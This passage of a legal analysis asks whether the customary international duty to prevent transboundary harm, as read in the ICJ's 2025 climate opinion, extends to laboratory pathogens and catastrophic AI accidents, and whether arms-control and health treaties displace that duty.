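A leaked pathogen causes physical harm on any reading of the 2001 Articles, but a critic can still doubt that the duty to prevent covers it. The Washington farmers lived a few miles from the smelter and could see what it was doing to their crops. A laboratory accident might harm every country, and nobody knows how likely one is. Critics conclude from this contrast that the duty governs only damage passing directly from one state to another, not global risks, and that it applies only to a risk whose nature scientists have established. The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 badly weakened the first claim but gave some support to the second.

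### Direct damage and global risk

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. According to the Court's answer, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), most participants thought that the customary duty applied to greenhouse gases. Others thought that it covered only direct cross-border harm, as in the Court's earlier cases, and that climate change was different because it is cumulative and global.

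The dissenting states included China, the United States and India, the three largest national emitters. The United States (2024) quoted several of the others in written comments of August 2024, where it was collecting evidence for its own side. The Nordic countries said jointly that the existing rule on transboundary environmental harm could not be transposed to climate change. India said that pollution and climate change must not be conflated. Canada thought the subject too new to have enough state practice behind a customary norm. China considered the prevention principle inapplicable, although it accepted that due diligence applied in principle.

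These states were right that the facts differ. The earlier cases concerned sources with known locations, such as a smelter, a mill or a road. Greenhouse gases come from countless sources in every country, mix in the atmosphere, and cause damage much later through a long chain of causes.

The Court answered in a few lines that the duty "is not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm", quoting its 1996 sentence about the environment of other states "or of areas beyond national control". It then applied the duty to the climate system, which it called an integral part of the environment.

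The inference is rather quick. A duty to protect the high seas, which lie beyond national control, shows that the harm need not fall on another state's territory, but not that the duty covers harm to which every state contributes. The Court dealt with that later in the opinion, where it said that a risk of significant harm can arise from the combined acts of many states even if nobody can work out one state's share. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), Jutta Brunnée, a law professor in Toronto, welcomes the ruling and notes that all the Court's earlier judgments on the rule came from disputes about cross-border effects. Whether the Court applied old law or made new law is a separate dispute, but its conclusion was clear and the judges adopted the opinion unanimously.

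The ruling helps proponents of the extension, but they should be careful how far they rely on it, because every sentence on the duty's scope is about the environment. The Court applied the duty to the climate because the climate is part of the environment. Harm from radioactive fallout or gene drives easily counts as environmental. Harm from a human epidemic might count too, since the Court repeated its earlier remark that the environment includes human health. But an AI agent that shuts down a hospital does not damage the environment in any ordinary sense.

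Proponents can find more support in one clause of the opinion. In summarising the majority's position, the Court mentioned "the general nature of the no harm principle from which the Court derived" the environmental duty, and it cited *Corfu Channel*. If the environmental duty derives from a broader principle, that principle may also support other duties. But the clause is part of a summary of states' arguments, and the Court did not say what the broader principle requires.

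The United States had urged the Court not to extend the duty beyond the environment. It pointed out that *Corfu Channel* refers to acts "contrary to the rights of other States", and that Britain already had a right of innocent passage through the channel. On that reading, an injured state must identify a right that the accident violated before a court can ask whether the state of origin was careful.

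The geographical part of the objection has therefore largely failed. If the duty covers a gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere, distance and the number of victims are no reason to exclude a virus. The duty's subject matter is still disputed, and the climate opinion does little to settle that dispute.

### One source and many victims

In one respect, a laboratory pandemic or an AI accident is closer to *Trail Smelter* than climate change is, because the harm starts at one site, with one operator, under one government that could have stepped in. A government that closes a careless laboratory removes that laboratory's risk whatever other governments do. The Court drew a similar contrast between climate change and ordinary transboundary harm, explaining that the climate risk comes from the sum of emissions over time rather than any single activity, and that states can avert it only through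 a coordinated response.

Proponents can argue that if the duty covers the hard case of climate change, with its billion exhaust pipes, it must also cover the easier case of a single laboratory. This is persuasive on who caused the harm and who could have prevented it. Scientists can rarely say how much of a given flood is due to a given country's coal plants, whereas everyone knows in advance which government is responsible for a laboratory. But the argument is not persuasive on whether there will be any harm, because scientists can show that emissions are warming the planet, and nobody can show that a laboratory accident will happen.

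The single source may also be hard to find afterwards. Scientists could measure the smelter's fumes over several seasons, but the origin of COVID-19 remained in dispute for years. The state under suspicion usually holds the records that might settle such a dispute.

Brunnée's account on Völkerrechtsblog makes this less of a problem. She thinks the Court's earlier judgments appeared to find no breach of the duty unless harm followed. In 2025, however, the Court said that a failure to take appropriate action may be wrongful whether or not it causes harm. A state can therefore demand that another government start supervising its laboratories without proving where a virus came from, because the lack of supervision is the breach. It would still need that proof to claim compensation for a pandemic.

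AI fits the single-source picture less well than laboratories do. A company may train a system in one country, but if it publishes the system's weights (the numbers that encode what the system has learned), people anywhere can copy and alter it. Several companies in different countries are also building similar systems. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%, and it falls only to about 8.6% if one government makes its own developer perfectly safe.

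That partly resembles the climate problem. The Court's treatment of cumulative risk would help proponents of extending the duty, since the Court expects each state to act on its own contribution. Brunnée thinks this rules out the excuse that one state's share is too small to matter.

### Notifying and consulting every state

The procedures in the 2001 Articles show the law's bilateral origins most clearly. If an assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the assessment and the available technical information. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Any of the states concerned can ask for consultations to seek a solution based on an "equitable balance of interests".

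The Articles list factors for that balance, including the degree of risk and the means of reducing it, the value of the activity to the state of origin compared with the potential harm elsewhere, and how much each side will contribute to the cost of prevention. The states should also consider whether the activity could take place somewhere else or in another way, and what standards the affected state applies to the same activity at home. If they cannot agree, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

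This is a sensible way for Argentina and Uruguay to discuss a pulp mill. But suppose a government is deciding whether to license research that would make an influenza virus more transmissible. It would owe notice to more than 190 states, and any of them could ask for consultations. Some would have similar laboratories. Many would benefit from a vaccine developed through the research, so there would be a less clear distinction between states that gain from the activity and states that only bear the risk. The notified states' rules on such research would range from strict to non-existent, so comparing standards would not give a single answer.

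Sharing information would be difficult too. A full technical account of the experiment could help someone to repeat it, and one of an advanced AI system could give away commercial and military secrets. The Articles let a state withhold information vital to national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, provided that it cooperates in good faith and supplies as much as it can. This exception might cover a few details of a pulp mill, but it could cover nearly everything that another government would want to know about the most advanced AI systems. It is also unclear whether a state would have to give notice when a system is trained, when it is released or each time it is used.

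These difficulties do not rule out extending the duty, because the procedures are more flexible than they look. The Articles allow for more than one affected state and require states to seek help from international organisations where necessary. A government could notify the World Health Organization instead of contacting 190 governments separately.

The Court adapted the procedures to climate change in a similar way. It said that due diligence "sometimes" implies notice and consultation, when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to talk to settle on the right measures. It also accepted that states may assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities, with individual assessments for particularly significant projects. By analogy, a government might assess a class of virus experiments together and give individual notice only of the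 most dangerous ones.

Someone would still have to decide which experiments those are, and the Articles create no institution to do so. The Court recognised a customary duty to cooperate, which requires good-faith efforts towards collective action. But that duty also concerns the environment, and it does not oblige states to conclude a treaty. Although custom can require governments to talk to one another, it cannot create an office to receive replies from 190 of them.

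When everyone is at risk, more states may also be able to bring a complaint. Brunnée reports that the Court described the obligations to protect the climate system and the rest of the environment as owed to all states, so a state can invoke them without having suffered any harm. If the duty covers dangerous laboratories, a country could in principle object to one on the other side of the world. To sue, it would still need a court with jurisdiction, which depends on the other state's consent.

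### A stringent standard for an established risk

Critics who think the duty requires an established risk can find some support in how the Court set the standard of care. The due diligence required of a state normally depends on its circumstances, but the Court thought it could sometimes identify a general standard based on the overall character of the risk.

The Court found this especially appropriate for climate change because the specific character of the risk was "indisputably established". It relied for that finding on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, and added that the risk was universal, general and urgent. It concluded that the standard was "stringent" and that states owed a heightened degree of vigilance.

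Settled science was therefore only part of the reason for the stringent standard. An engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system could also endanger every state, and proponents of extending the duty would call both risks urgent. But neither has scientific agreement close to what the IPCC reported on warming. The Court did not say whether a universal and urgent danger would justify a stringent standard when experts disagree about its probability.

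Other passages suggest an answer. The Court said that the standard becomes more demanding as the probability and seriousness of the possible harm increase, and that it will be more demanding for all states where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. The climate standard therefore may not apply to a state where the probability of harm is disputed, but the severity of the possible harm may still raise the standard.

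How far it rises depends heavily on which experts the court believes. Suppose everyone agrees that an escape from a certain laboratory would kill a million people, but one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 100,000. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year on the higher estimate and 10 on the lower. A government that accepted the higher estimate could hardly justify letting the laboratory continue unchanged, while one that accepted the lower might reasonably settle for regular inspections. The Court called for an assessment of risk and harm combined, but gave no formula for combining them and no rule for choosing between experts.

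Disagreement does not excuse inaction, though. The Court said that states must seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk, as far as their capabilities allow. It also agreed with the law-of-the-sea tribunal's 2011 view that a state falls short of its duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk. A rich state that hosts dangerous research should therefore at least investigate the danger, have it assessed before authorising the work, and take the precautions that are worth their cost on any credible estimate. This is much less than the Court demands on climate change, but a state could easily fail to do it.

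The kind of uncertainty also differs by technology. The effects of radiation are well known, and reactors have failed before. Laboratories can certainly leak, since the SARS virus escaped from one in Beijing in 2004, but it is uncertain how often they will and how bad a leak might be. Experts disagree about whether the worst danger from AI exists at all. The demand for an established risk is therefore a weak objection to covering nuclear technology and biology, and is strongest against a duty to prevent human extinction by AI. It is weaker against a duty to prevent smaller AI accidents, such as the failure of a hospital network, because it is easy to describe how they would happen.

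### How much a state must know

The United States took a narrower view of when the duty begins. It said any such duty would be one of effort, and would arise only once a state was generally aware of the harm or the risk, judged by what people understood at the time. Theoretical writings in the scientific literature would not be enough. If no harm had yet occurred, the risk would have to be "qualified and quantified", including its probability and potential magnitude. Once the duty arose, the state would have wide discretion in choosing its measures.

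The comments illustrate this with the early history of climate science. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius predicted in 1896 that carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but he expected this to give people a better climate. Guy Callendar, a British engineer, thought in the late 1930s that warming might prevent another ice age. Both men understood how emissions cause warming but did not foresee the damage. The United States said that states became generally aware of the danger in the late 1980s, and accepted that all states are aware of it today.

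The warning against hindsight is sound, and the International Law Commission took the same view. But a test of general awareness might not protect a government that hosts AI developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes public warnings from political leaders. Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the UN Secretary-General spoke of an "existential threat" in January 2024. After such statements, a government would find it hard to claim that only theorists knew of the risk.

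The demand that risk be quantified is a more serious obstacle. There is no accepted way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a strict requirement to do so could delay the duty until there was data from a first disaster. The Court did not adopt such a requirement. "Plausible indications" is a lower threshold, and under the Commission's objective test a government cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate.

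### Precaution as a rule and as a guide

Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. They argue that states must regulate it anyway, because the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now extends to any existential risk. Combined with the right to life, they say, the principle gives states a positive obligation to regulate the development of AI.

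The best-known version of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which countries adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version does not specify any particular measure.

Druzin and colleagues show that versions of the principle appear in many environmental treaties and in agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They point out that the Rio Declaration and its 1972 predecessor put human beings at the centre of environmental protection. They also compare AI with climate change in 1991, when the evidence was weaker. Vanuatu's ambassador said then that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

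The ambassador's argument is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not show that the law requires them outside environmental protection. Rules in other fields support the argument less than they seem to. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety says that a member "may" adopt provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. The biosafety protocol to the biodiversity treaty lets a state restrict imports of modified organisms despite uncertainty. Both allow a state to keep out a risky product, which is different from requiring it to restrict its own industry. A European Union court extended precaution to health and consumer safety, but as a principle of EU law.

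Druzin and colleagues acknowledge contrary authorities in their notes. A WTO panel found in 2006 that the legal debate over the status of the precautionary principle was still going on, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. The United States denied that it was customary law even for the environment. Some treaties oblige states to take precautions, some permit them to, and others only bar them from using uncertainty as an excuse for not acting. The United States also noted that the ICJ had not recognised the principle as custom in any of the three earlier cases in which applicants had raised it.

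In the climate opinion, the Court took a position between these two. It listed precaution among the "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying other rules, but it agreed that precaution is an integral part of due diligence under the duty to prevent environmental harm. A state that already owes the duty must therefore take precautions, and the Court rejected the United States' position on that point. The Court did not say that precaution creates a duty where none exists.

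This is a problem for Druzin and colleagues, who need the precautionary principle both to answer the complaint that the science is unsettled and to show that the duty to prevent harm covers AI. The principle can answer the complaint if some other rule already obliges states to prevent the harm, but it cannot establish that such a rule covers AI. Proponents have a fairly good argument that the duty applies to laboratory leaks, and precaution then strengthens that duty, but they have to establish that the duty applies to AI before they can rely on precaution there.

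Another old complaint is that the precautionary principle gives a government no way to decide which risk to avoid. Druzin and colleagues quote the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thought the principle threatened to forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. For instance, delaying AI might delay medical treatments. The Rio version is less vulnerable to this objection than a blanket rule of caution, since it covers only serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. But people who disagree about the probability of disaster will also disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

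### The right to life

The right to life could provide the separate duty that precaution requires. It protects people whether or not the environment is harmed, so it avoids the main limit of the climate opinion.

The United States objected to using human rights law in this way for climate change. It argued that a state generally owes human rights obligations only to people within its own territory, and that those obligations, with very limited exceptions, do not include a duty to regulate private actors, who cause most emissions. It also argued that no state can protect its population from climate change by acting alone.

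These objections are weaker when applied to AI. A catastrophe that threatened humanity would also kill people in the state of origin, so that state could owe its own people a duty to regulate even if it owed nothing to foreigners. A state that supervises a dangerous developer can also prevent an accident there on its own, although it cannot remove the risk from developers elsewhere. But a duty to the state's own people would help other countries only incidentally. It would not cover an accident whose victims were all abroad, unless courts adopted the Inter-American Court's broader view, which is based on control over the harmful activity.

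How far states must regulate private actors is disputed. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life through serious gaps in its climate policy. The court was applying a regional treaty that neither the United States nor China has joined. The argument from the right to life may therefore succeed in Europe before it does in the countries with the most advanced developers.

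### Testing a state's diligence

Even if the duty applies, a court needs a way to tell whether a state has complied, and the climate opinion offers little help. In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer (2026) observes that the Court called the standard stringent and said its content "should be determined objectively", but did not clearly identify a method for determining it.

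One method would be to calculate each state's fair share of the global effort. The Dutch Supreme Court did something like this in the *Urgenda* case of 2019, when it held that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. Mayer notes that few courts have followed it, mostly because they thought setting such targets was not a court's job. The method would not work for AI, because there is no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide to share out.

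Mayer thinks that the Court hinted at a different method, based on "indicia", or indicators. A diligent state can be expected to take certain steps, and a court may presume that a state that repeatedly fails to take them is not being diligent, though the state can try to rebut this. The indicators include specific legal obligations, such as impact assessment, and non-binding standards based on the idea of diligence. A court would also check whether the state's conduct is consistent with its own goals. Mayer compares this method with the Swiss case, in which the European judges relied on several "critical lacunae", or gaps, to find that Switzerland's overall effort was inadequate.

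Mayer had already defended this approach in a 2022 book, so he may be reading his own view into the opinion. But the Court does say, in the United Nations text, that the elements of due diligence provide guidance "individually and in combination". The method is also easier to apply to AI than any fixed target. The table lists possible indicators.

| Indicator | Evidence in a climate case | Nearest equivalent for a state that hosts frontier AI developers |
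|---|---|---|
| The state's own goals | National targets and long-term plans | Official statements and policies on catastrophic risk |
| Consistency | Policies that match the targets | Rules and funding that match the statements |
| Regulation | Binding rules for emitters, with monitoring and enforcement | Binding safety rules for developers, with inspection and penalties |
| Prior assessment | Impact assessments for significant projects | Assessment of possible harm abroad before training or release |
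| Information | Emissions inventories and use of IPCC reports | Access to safety tests and the expertise to check them |
| Cooperation | Treaty reports, notice and negotiation | Warnings to other states and joint work on standards |
| International standards | Climate treaties and the decisions of their member states | General AI principles, with little on catastrophic risk |

Druzin and colleagues recount that US President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 and that the Trump administration had revoked it by early 2025. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, so Druzin and colleagues are too harsh when they say it dealt only with matters such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. In California, where many of the developers are based, the legislature passed a bill that would have required them,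 before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

On this record, the United States would do reasonably well on information, since a federal institute was testing some models by agreement with their developers. It would do worse on regulation and prior assessment, because no general federal law required developers to assess the risk to other countries before training or releasing a model. The government had also thought the danger serious enough to demand test results, then withdrew the demand. Governments may change their policies, but a court would want to know whether this one had reassessed the risk before doing so.

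The international standards would add a little. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, call for mechanisms to override or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. The principles are not binding and leave much to each government's judgment.

A court could probably presume a lack of diligence from these gaps, but the United States would have a serious reply. It could point to the voluntary tests, the developers' own safeguards and ordinary liability law. It could add that experts disagree about the danger and that no international standard specified what it should require.

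The United States would find the lack of prior assessment the hardest gap to defend, because an assessment costs little compared with the possible harm, and uncertainty about a risk is a reason to assess it. The verdict would also depend on the date, because in September 2025 California enacted a narrower law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A court would count that law in favour of the United States, since international law attributes the acts of a federal unit to the country as a whole.

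Mayer leaves open which indicators a court should use and how to weigh them. This weakness in the method matters more for AI than for climate change. In a climate case, the treaties supply most of the indicators, and the Court said that full compliance with those treaties in good faith suggests that a state is also substantially complying with its customary duties. A government that hosts AI developers has no comparable benchmark. Judges would have to choose the indicators themselves, and a government that had tried to comply could not have known their choice in advance.

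## The objection that arms control and health treaties displace the general duty

Some critics of the extension think the treaties on nuclear technology, biological weapons and epidemics are the whole of international law on those subjects, and so leave no room for a general duty borrowed from pollution cases. States have spent decades negotiating these treaties, and governments have many international standards to follow if they host reactors or virus laboratories, but few if they host AI developers.

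### Bargains and their gaps

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they kept access to civilian nuclear technology, and all the parties promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The International Health Regulations of 2005 require a state to report dangerous outbreaks quickly and in exchange protect it from needless restrictions on travel and trade.

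All three treaties leave things out, and critics regard the omissions as part of the bargain. A government may have accepted the ban on biological weapons partly because no foreigner would inspect its laboratories. If one of those laboratories leaks and a court applying the general duty finds that the government supervised it badly, the government has broken an obligation that is not in the Convention, that it might have refused to accept, and for which it received nothing.

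Australia made a similar argument to the International Court of Justice in the climate case, in a passage that the United States quoted. Australia argued that because so many states had joined the climate treaties, the Court should not find that custom had developed to impose "obligations of a different kind" on the same problem. The United States (2024) also recalled a complaint it had made in 2014, when the International Law Commission was taking up the protection of the atmosphere. It had warned that drawing broad rules from treaties on particular problems could be harmful if this undermined differences that negotiators had carefully built into those treaties.

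### Displacing a rule and spelling it out

Lawyers usually put this objection in terms of *lex specialis*, the maxim that a specific rule may take precedence over a general one. The maxim covers two different effects. A specific rule can displace the general one, as when the law tells drivers to stop at red lights but lets ambulances go through them. A specific rule can also spell out what the general rule requires in a particular setting, while the general rule still applies. If the law tells drivers to keep to a safe speed and sets a limit of 30 kilometres an hour outside schools, someone who drives at 30 there on black ice has still broken the general rule.

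The Court recognised both effects in its climate opinion. According to the United Nations text, a specific rule sometimes takes precedence over more general rules and sometimes elaborates them, in which case the general rules still play a role in interpretation. *From ‘Nuclear Weapons’ to ‘Climate Change’* (Kiani, 2025) traces the maxim through the Court's decisions since 1996 and finds that the Court has generally avoided using it to exclude other law. Kiani also cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who thinks the maxim can help judges avoid a conflict between rules but cannot resolve one.

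Objectors need to show either that the Biological Weapons Convention displaces the duty to prevent transboundary harm, or that it is so complete that a state which obeys it has done everything due diligence could require. A state that obeys the Convention owes its neighbours nothing more for a laboratory leak if the treaty displaces the duty. If the treaty only makes the duty more specific, the state still owes them due diligence, though a judge would look to the Convention for guidance on what that involves.

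### The displacement argument in the climate case

Several large emitters argued in the climate case that the climate treaties displaced the general duty. Columbia Law School's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) reports that the states favouring a narrow view of the applicable law at the December 2024 hearings included the United States, Britain, Germany, the Nordic countries, China, Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. China and Russia called the climate treaties *lex specialis* outright, and Saudi Arabia said they gave "a complete answer" to the Court's questions. The Nordic countries added that the 2015 Paris Agreement should prevail because it was the latest and most precise treaty.

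Kiani groups the United States with Saudi Arabia, but the American position was milder. In its March 2024 statement, the United States wrote that giving priority to the Paris Agreement "would not displace a customary rule of due diligence". It thought that a state which carried out the Agreement would satisfy any such rule, the fallback argument discussed below.

Many other states, most of them from the global South, argued that the treaties do not displace the general duty. Antigua and Barbuda accused high emitters of using the treaties to avoid accountability. Samoa pointed out that other rules of international law had applied for much of the time that states were causing the damage. Mexico argued that a special rule excludes a general one only if the two clearly conflict or the parties explicitly intended the exclusion.

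The Court adopted a test close to Mexico's, taking the wording from the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility. Under this test, two rules on the same subject coexist unless they are actually inconsistent with each other or states have shown "a discernible intention that one provision is to exclude the other".

The Court found no inconsistency between the climate treaties and the rest of international law. It noted that the preambles of the two main treaties refer to other rules and principles, and inferred that the parties considered those rules relevant. It also found no intention to exclude them, either in the texts or in the treaties' object and purpose.

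The states that favoured displacement had stressed how carefully the climate treaties balance competing interests. The Court answered that careful negotiation does not in itself show an intention to exclude other law. The parties knew what other law existed and could have excluded it. The law-of-the-sea tribunal had rejected a similar argument in 2024. Shrivastava explains in *Rejecting Lex Specialis, Affirming Systemic Integration* that the tribunal treated the law-of-the-sea convention and the climate treaties as complementary, and held that a state does not satisfy the convention merely by complying with the Paris Agreement.

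The test is difficult to meet, because one rule can hinder the aim of another without being inconsistent with it. Kiani cites an investment dispute in which arbitrators found that Colombia had breached a free-trade agreement with Canada. They held that the agreement's environmental exception did not release Colombia from compensating the investor, Eco Oro. Kiani thinks this might amount to an actual inconsistency with the duty to act on climate change. But a state can obey both rules by restricting mining and compensating the mining company, although this makes environmental protection more expensive.

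Lawyers disagree about how much the Court rejected. Four of its judges wrote in a joint declaration that it had "unequivocally" rejected the claim that the climate treaties are *lex specialis*. Kiani thinks this goes too far, because the Court ruled out only general displacement, and the treaties can still guide the interpretation of other rules. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Harmonization to Coexistence* treats treaties and custom more equally, interpreting the opinion to mean that both apply to the same subject matter. None of these readings supports the argument that the treaties exclude the duty to prevent.

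The Court's reasoning is weaker in one respect for the older arms control treaties. States that negotiated the Paris Agreement in 2015 knew that the Court had declared a general duty of prevention in 1996. *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* had been decided when states drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, but those states could hardly have had in mind a duty that required impact assessments and prior authorisation. Their silence is therefore poor evidence either that they expected such a duty to apply or that they meant to exclude it, and the test requires evidence of exclusion.

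Australia argues that courts should hesitate to find that a customary rule has formed at all where states have chosen to deal with a problem by treaty. This is not strictly an argument about displacement. It did not persuade the Court on climate change. For other technologies, whether the argument succeeds depends partly on whether the duty is an existing general rule or a new one, and partly on what states have accepted.

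### Nuclear weapons and self-defence

Objectors can find better support in the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which also declared the duty to be general law. Some states argued that any use of these weapons would violate environmental law, including the duty not to damage other states' environments. Others answered that the environmental treaties do not mention nuclear weapons, and that reading a ban into them would damage confidence in international negotiations.

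The International Court of Justice (1996) affirmed the duty but declined to let environmental law determine whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. It did not believe that states had meant their environmental treaties to take away their right of self-defence. It concluded that the most directly relevant law was the UN Charter's rules on force, the law of armed conflict and any specific treaties on nuclear weapons. The Court also observed that "the pattern until now" had been for specific instruments to outlaw weapons of mass destruction, and gave the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as examples.

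The Court reached this conclusion although it accepted that nuclear weapons could "destroy all civilization". An objector can argue that if general environmental duties gave way to specialised law even for nuclear weapons, they should also give way for less dangerous technologies. Some states had also cited the Court's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, in which it held that only rules a state has accepted can limit the level of its armaments.

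This is a serious argument, but the opinion concerns the deliberate use of weapons in war. The accidental explosion of a warhead in peacetime is not an act of self-defence. The International Law Commission made much the same distinction in its example of the weapons stockpile. A government also cannot bring every military laboratory under the law of war by calling its work defensive, because under the Charter the right of self-defence arises when an armed attack occurs.

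The Court did not set the general rules aside completely, even for states at war. It held that states must consider the environment when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. It also held that the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues in war. The law of armed conflict, as *lex specialis*, spells out that general rule by determining which killings are arbitrary. Kiani reports that the Court applied human rights law and the law of armed conflict together in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, and again in 2005, when it found that Uganda had violated both.

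The observation about weapons of mass destruction also concerns prohibitions, but the duty to prevent does not prohibit any activity. The 2001 Articles apply to activities that international law allows. A state may keep as many warheads as its treaties permit, provided it takes proper care to prevent them from harming other states.

The 1996 opinion limits the duty, however, because the Court took the view that environmental law does not remove the right of self-defence. If keeping missiles ready to launch breached due diligence because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, the duty would amount to a rule of partial disarmament and conflict with that view. The same limit would apply to an AI system that a state uses to defend itself during an armed conflict, but not to a company's system that gets out of control in peacetime or a military system that does so during development.

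### What the treaties provide

To meet the Court's test, a clause would have to make clear that the parties owe one another nothing further on the subject. None of the seven treaties in the table contains such a clause, although several spell out parts of the duty.

| Treaty | Decisive clause | Effect on the duty to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Article IV: "Nothing in this Treaty" affects the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy | Leaves it untouched |
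| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Article X: "the fullest possible exchange" of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes | Spells it out for weapons work; leaves it untouched for accidents |
| Biodiversity Convention (1992) | Article 3: activities must not "cause damage to the environment of other States" | Restates it |
| Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000) | Article 16: "appropriate measures to prevent unintentional transboundary movements" of modified organisms | Spells it out for those organisms |
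| International Health Regulations (2005) | Article 57: the Regulations "shall not affect the rights and obligations" of parties under other agreements | Spells out reporting and limits travel measures; leaves laboratory safety untouched |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Article 3: exempts national security activities, on the understanding that they are "consistent with applicable international law" | Leaves it untouched for exempt activities; spells out part of it for others |
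| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Sovereignty clause: gives the secretariat no authority "to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" domestic law | Leaves it untouched; adds some detail on laboratories |

### Reactors and weapons laboratories

Although Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an inalienable right to nuclear energy, it does not displace the general duty to prevent transboundary harm. The clause begins with the words "Nothing in this Treaty", so it protects the right against the Treaty's own restrictions and not against the rest of international law. The right also does not extend to running a reactor carelessly. A government can exercise it while licensing and inspecting its reactors and warning its neighbours of danger, so the right is consistent with the duty.

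The detailed law on reactor safety is in other treaties. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, a party must have a regulator for its civil nuclear plants, carry out safety assessments before construction, and consult nearby parties that a plant may affect. These requirements resemble those of the 2001 Articles and spell out the general duty for one technology.

Objectors can point to Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges parties to facilitate the exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and to implement the Convention without hampering one another's economic or technological development. The obligation about development governs only how states implement the Convention, so it does not restrict other rules. The obligation to share could occasionally conflict with the duty to prevent harm. Suppose scientists in one country want to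 test a vaccine, and ask scientists in another how they made an influenza virus more transmissible. Article X favours sharing the method, but the duty to prevent harm may favour withholding it if the requesting laboratory is unsafe.

A court could probably reconcile Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention with the duty of prevention. Article X calls for the fullest *possible* exchange, and another provision forbids parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons. A government could therefore share a research method on condition that the receiving laboratory meets certain safety standards. A refusal to share any such research would be harder to justify, and Article X would then limit what the government could do in the name of prevention.

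The other feature is the lack of any verification system. Critics infer that states refused to have their laboratories inspected, and that the duty would impose inspection anyway. But the states refused inspection by foreigners, whereas the duty requires a government to supervise laboratories on its own territory. The Convention already requires part of this, since Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons within its territory. Article IV specifies the duty for weapons work, but it barely applies to a legitimate vaccine laboratory with a faulty ventilation system. The objection does succeed against using the duty to require international inspections.

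### Epidemics

The health treaties deal more with outbreaks than with their causes. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. This is more precise than the customary duty to notify, which has no fixed deadline. But the Regulations do not require a government to license dangerous research or assess its risk to other countries.

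Article 57 preserves obligations under other international agreements but does not mention custom, so it does not expressly protect the duty. Proponents of the extension don't need express protection, because under the Court's test the objector must find a sign that the duty was excluded, and a clause that preserves other agreements is not such a sign.

The Regulations could come close to displacing the duty on one point. When a state goes beyond the Organization's recommendations, its measures must not restrict international traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would give adequate protection. Suppose a new virus spreads from a city, and other countries complain that the government should have stopped everyone from leaving. If testing travellers would have been enough, the Regulations forbade a total ban. A judge could hold that the Regulations prevail as the more specific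 rule, or that a forbidden measure was never "appropriate" under the general duty. Either way, the government was not obliged to close the city. This partly answers Young's worry that a duty to contain disease would lead governments to treat travellers as hazards.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization's members adopted in May 2025, has a sovereignty clause that supporters and critics both quote. The clause denies the Organization's secretariat any authority to change a country's laws or impose measures such as lockdowns and vaccine mandates. It limits the power of international officials and does not address what states owe one another. The Agreement also affirms states' right to legislate, but in accordance with the UN Charter and the principles of international law.

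The Agreement also covers laboratory safety. The parties' plans for preventing pandemics are to include measures against the accidental release of pathogens, taking national capacities into account. This gives some content to the duty of diligence and contradicts the view that states regard laboratory accidents as a purely domestic matter. But the obligation is soft, and a state could meet it with training and guidelines that do little to make a dangerous experiment safer.

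### Modified organisms

The treaties on biotechnology help proponents most. In the climate opinion, the Court found that Article 3 of the Biodiversity Convention "reflects the customary rule" of prevention. A state that releases a gene drive can hardly argue that this Convention displaces the duty, because the Convention restates it. Another article of the Convention requires parties to regulate or control the risks of modified organisms that are likely to damage the environment, taking human health into account.

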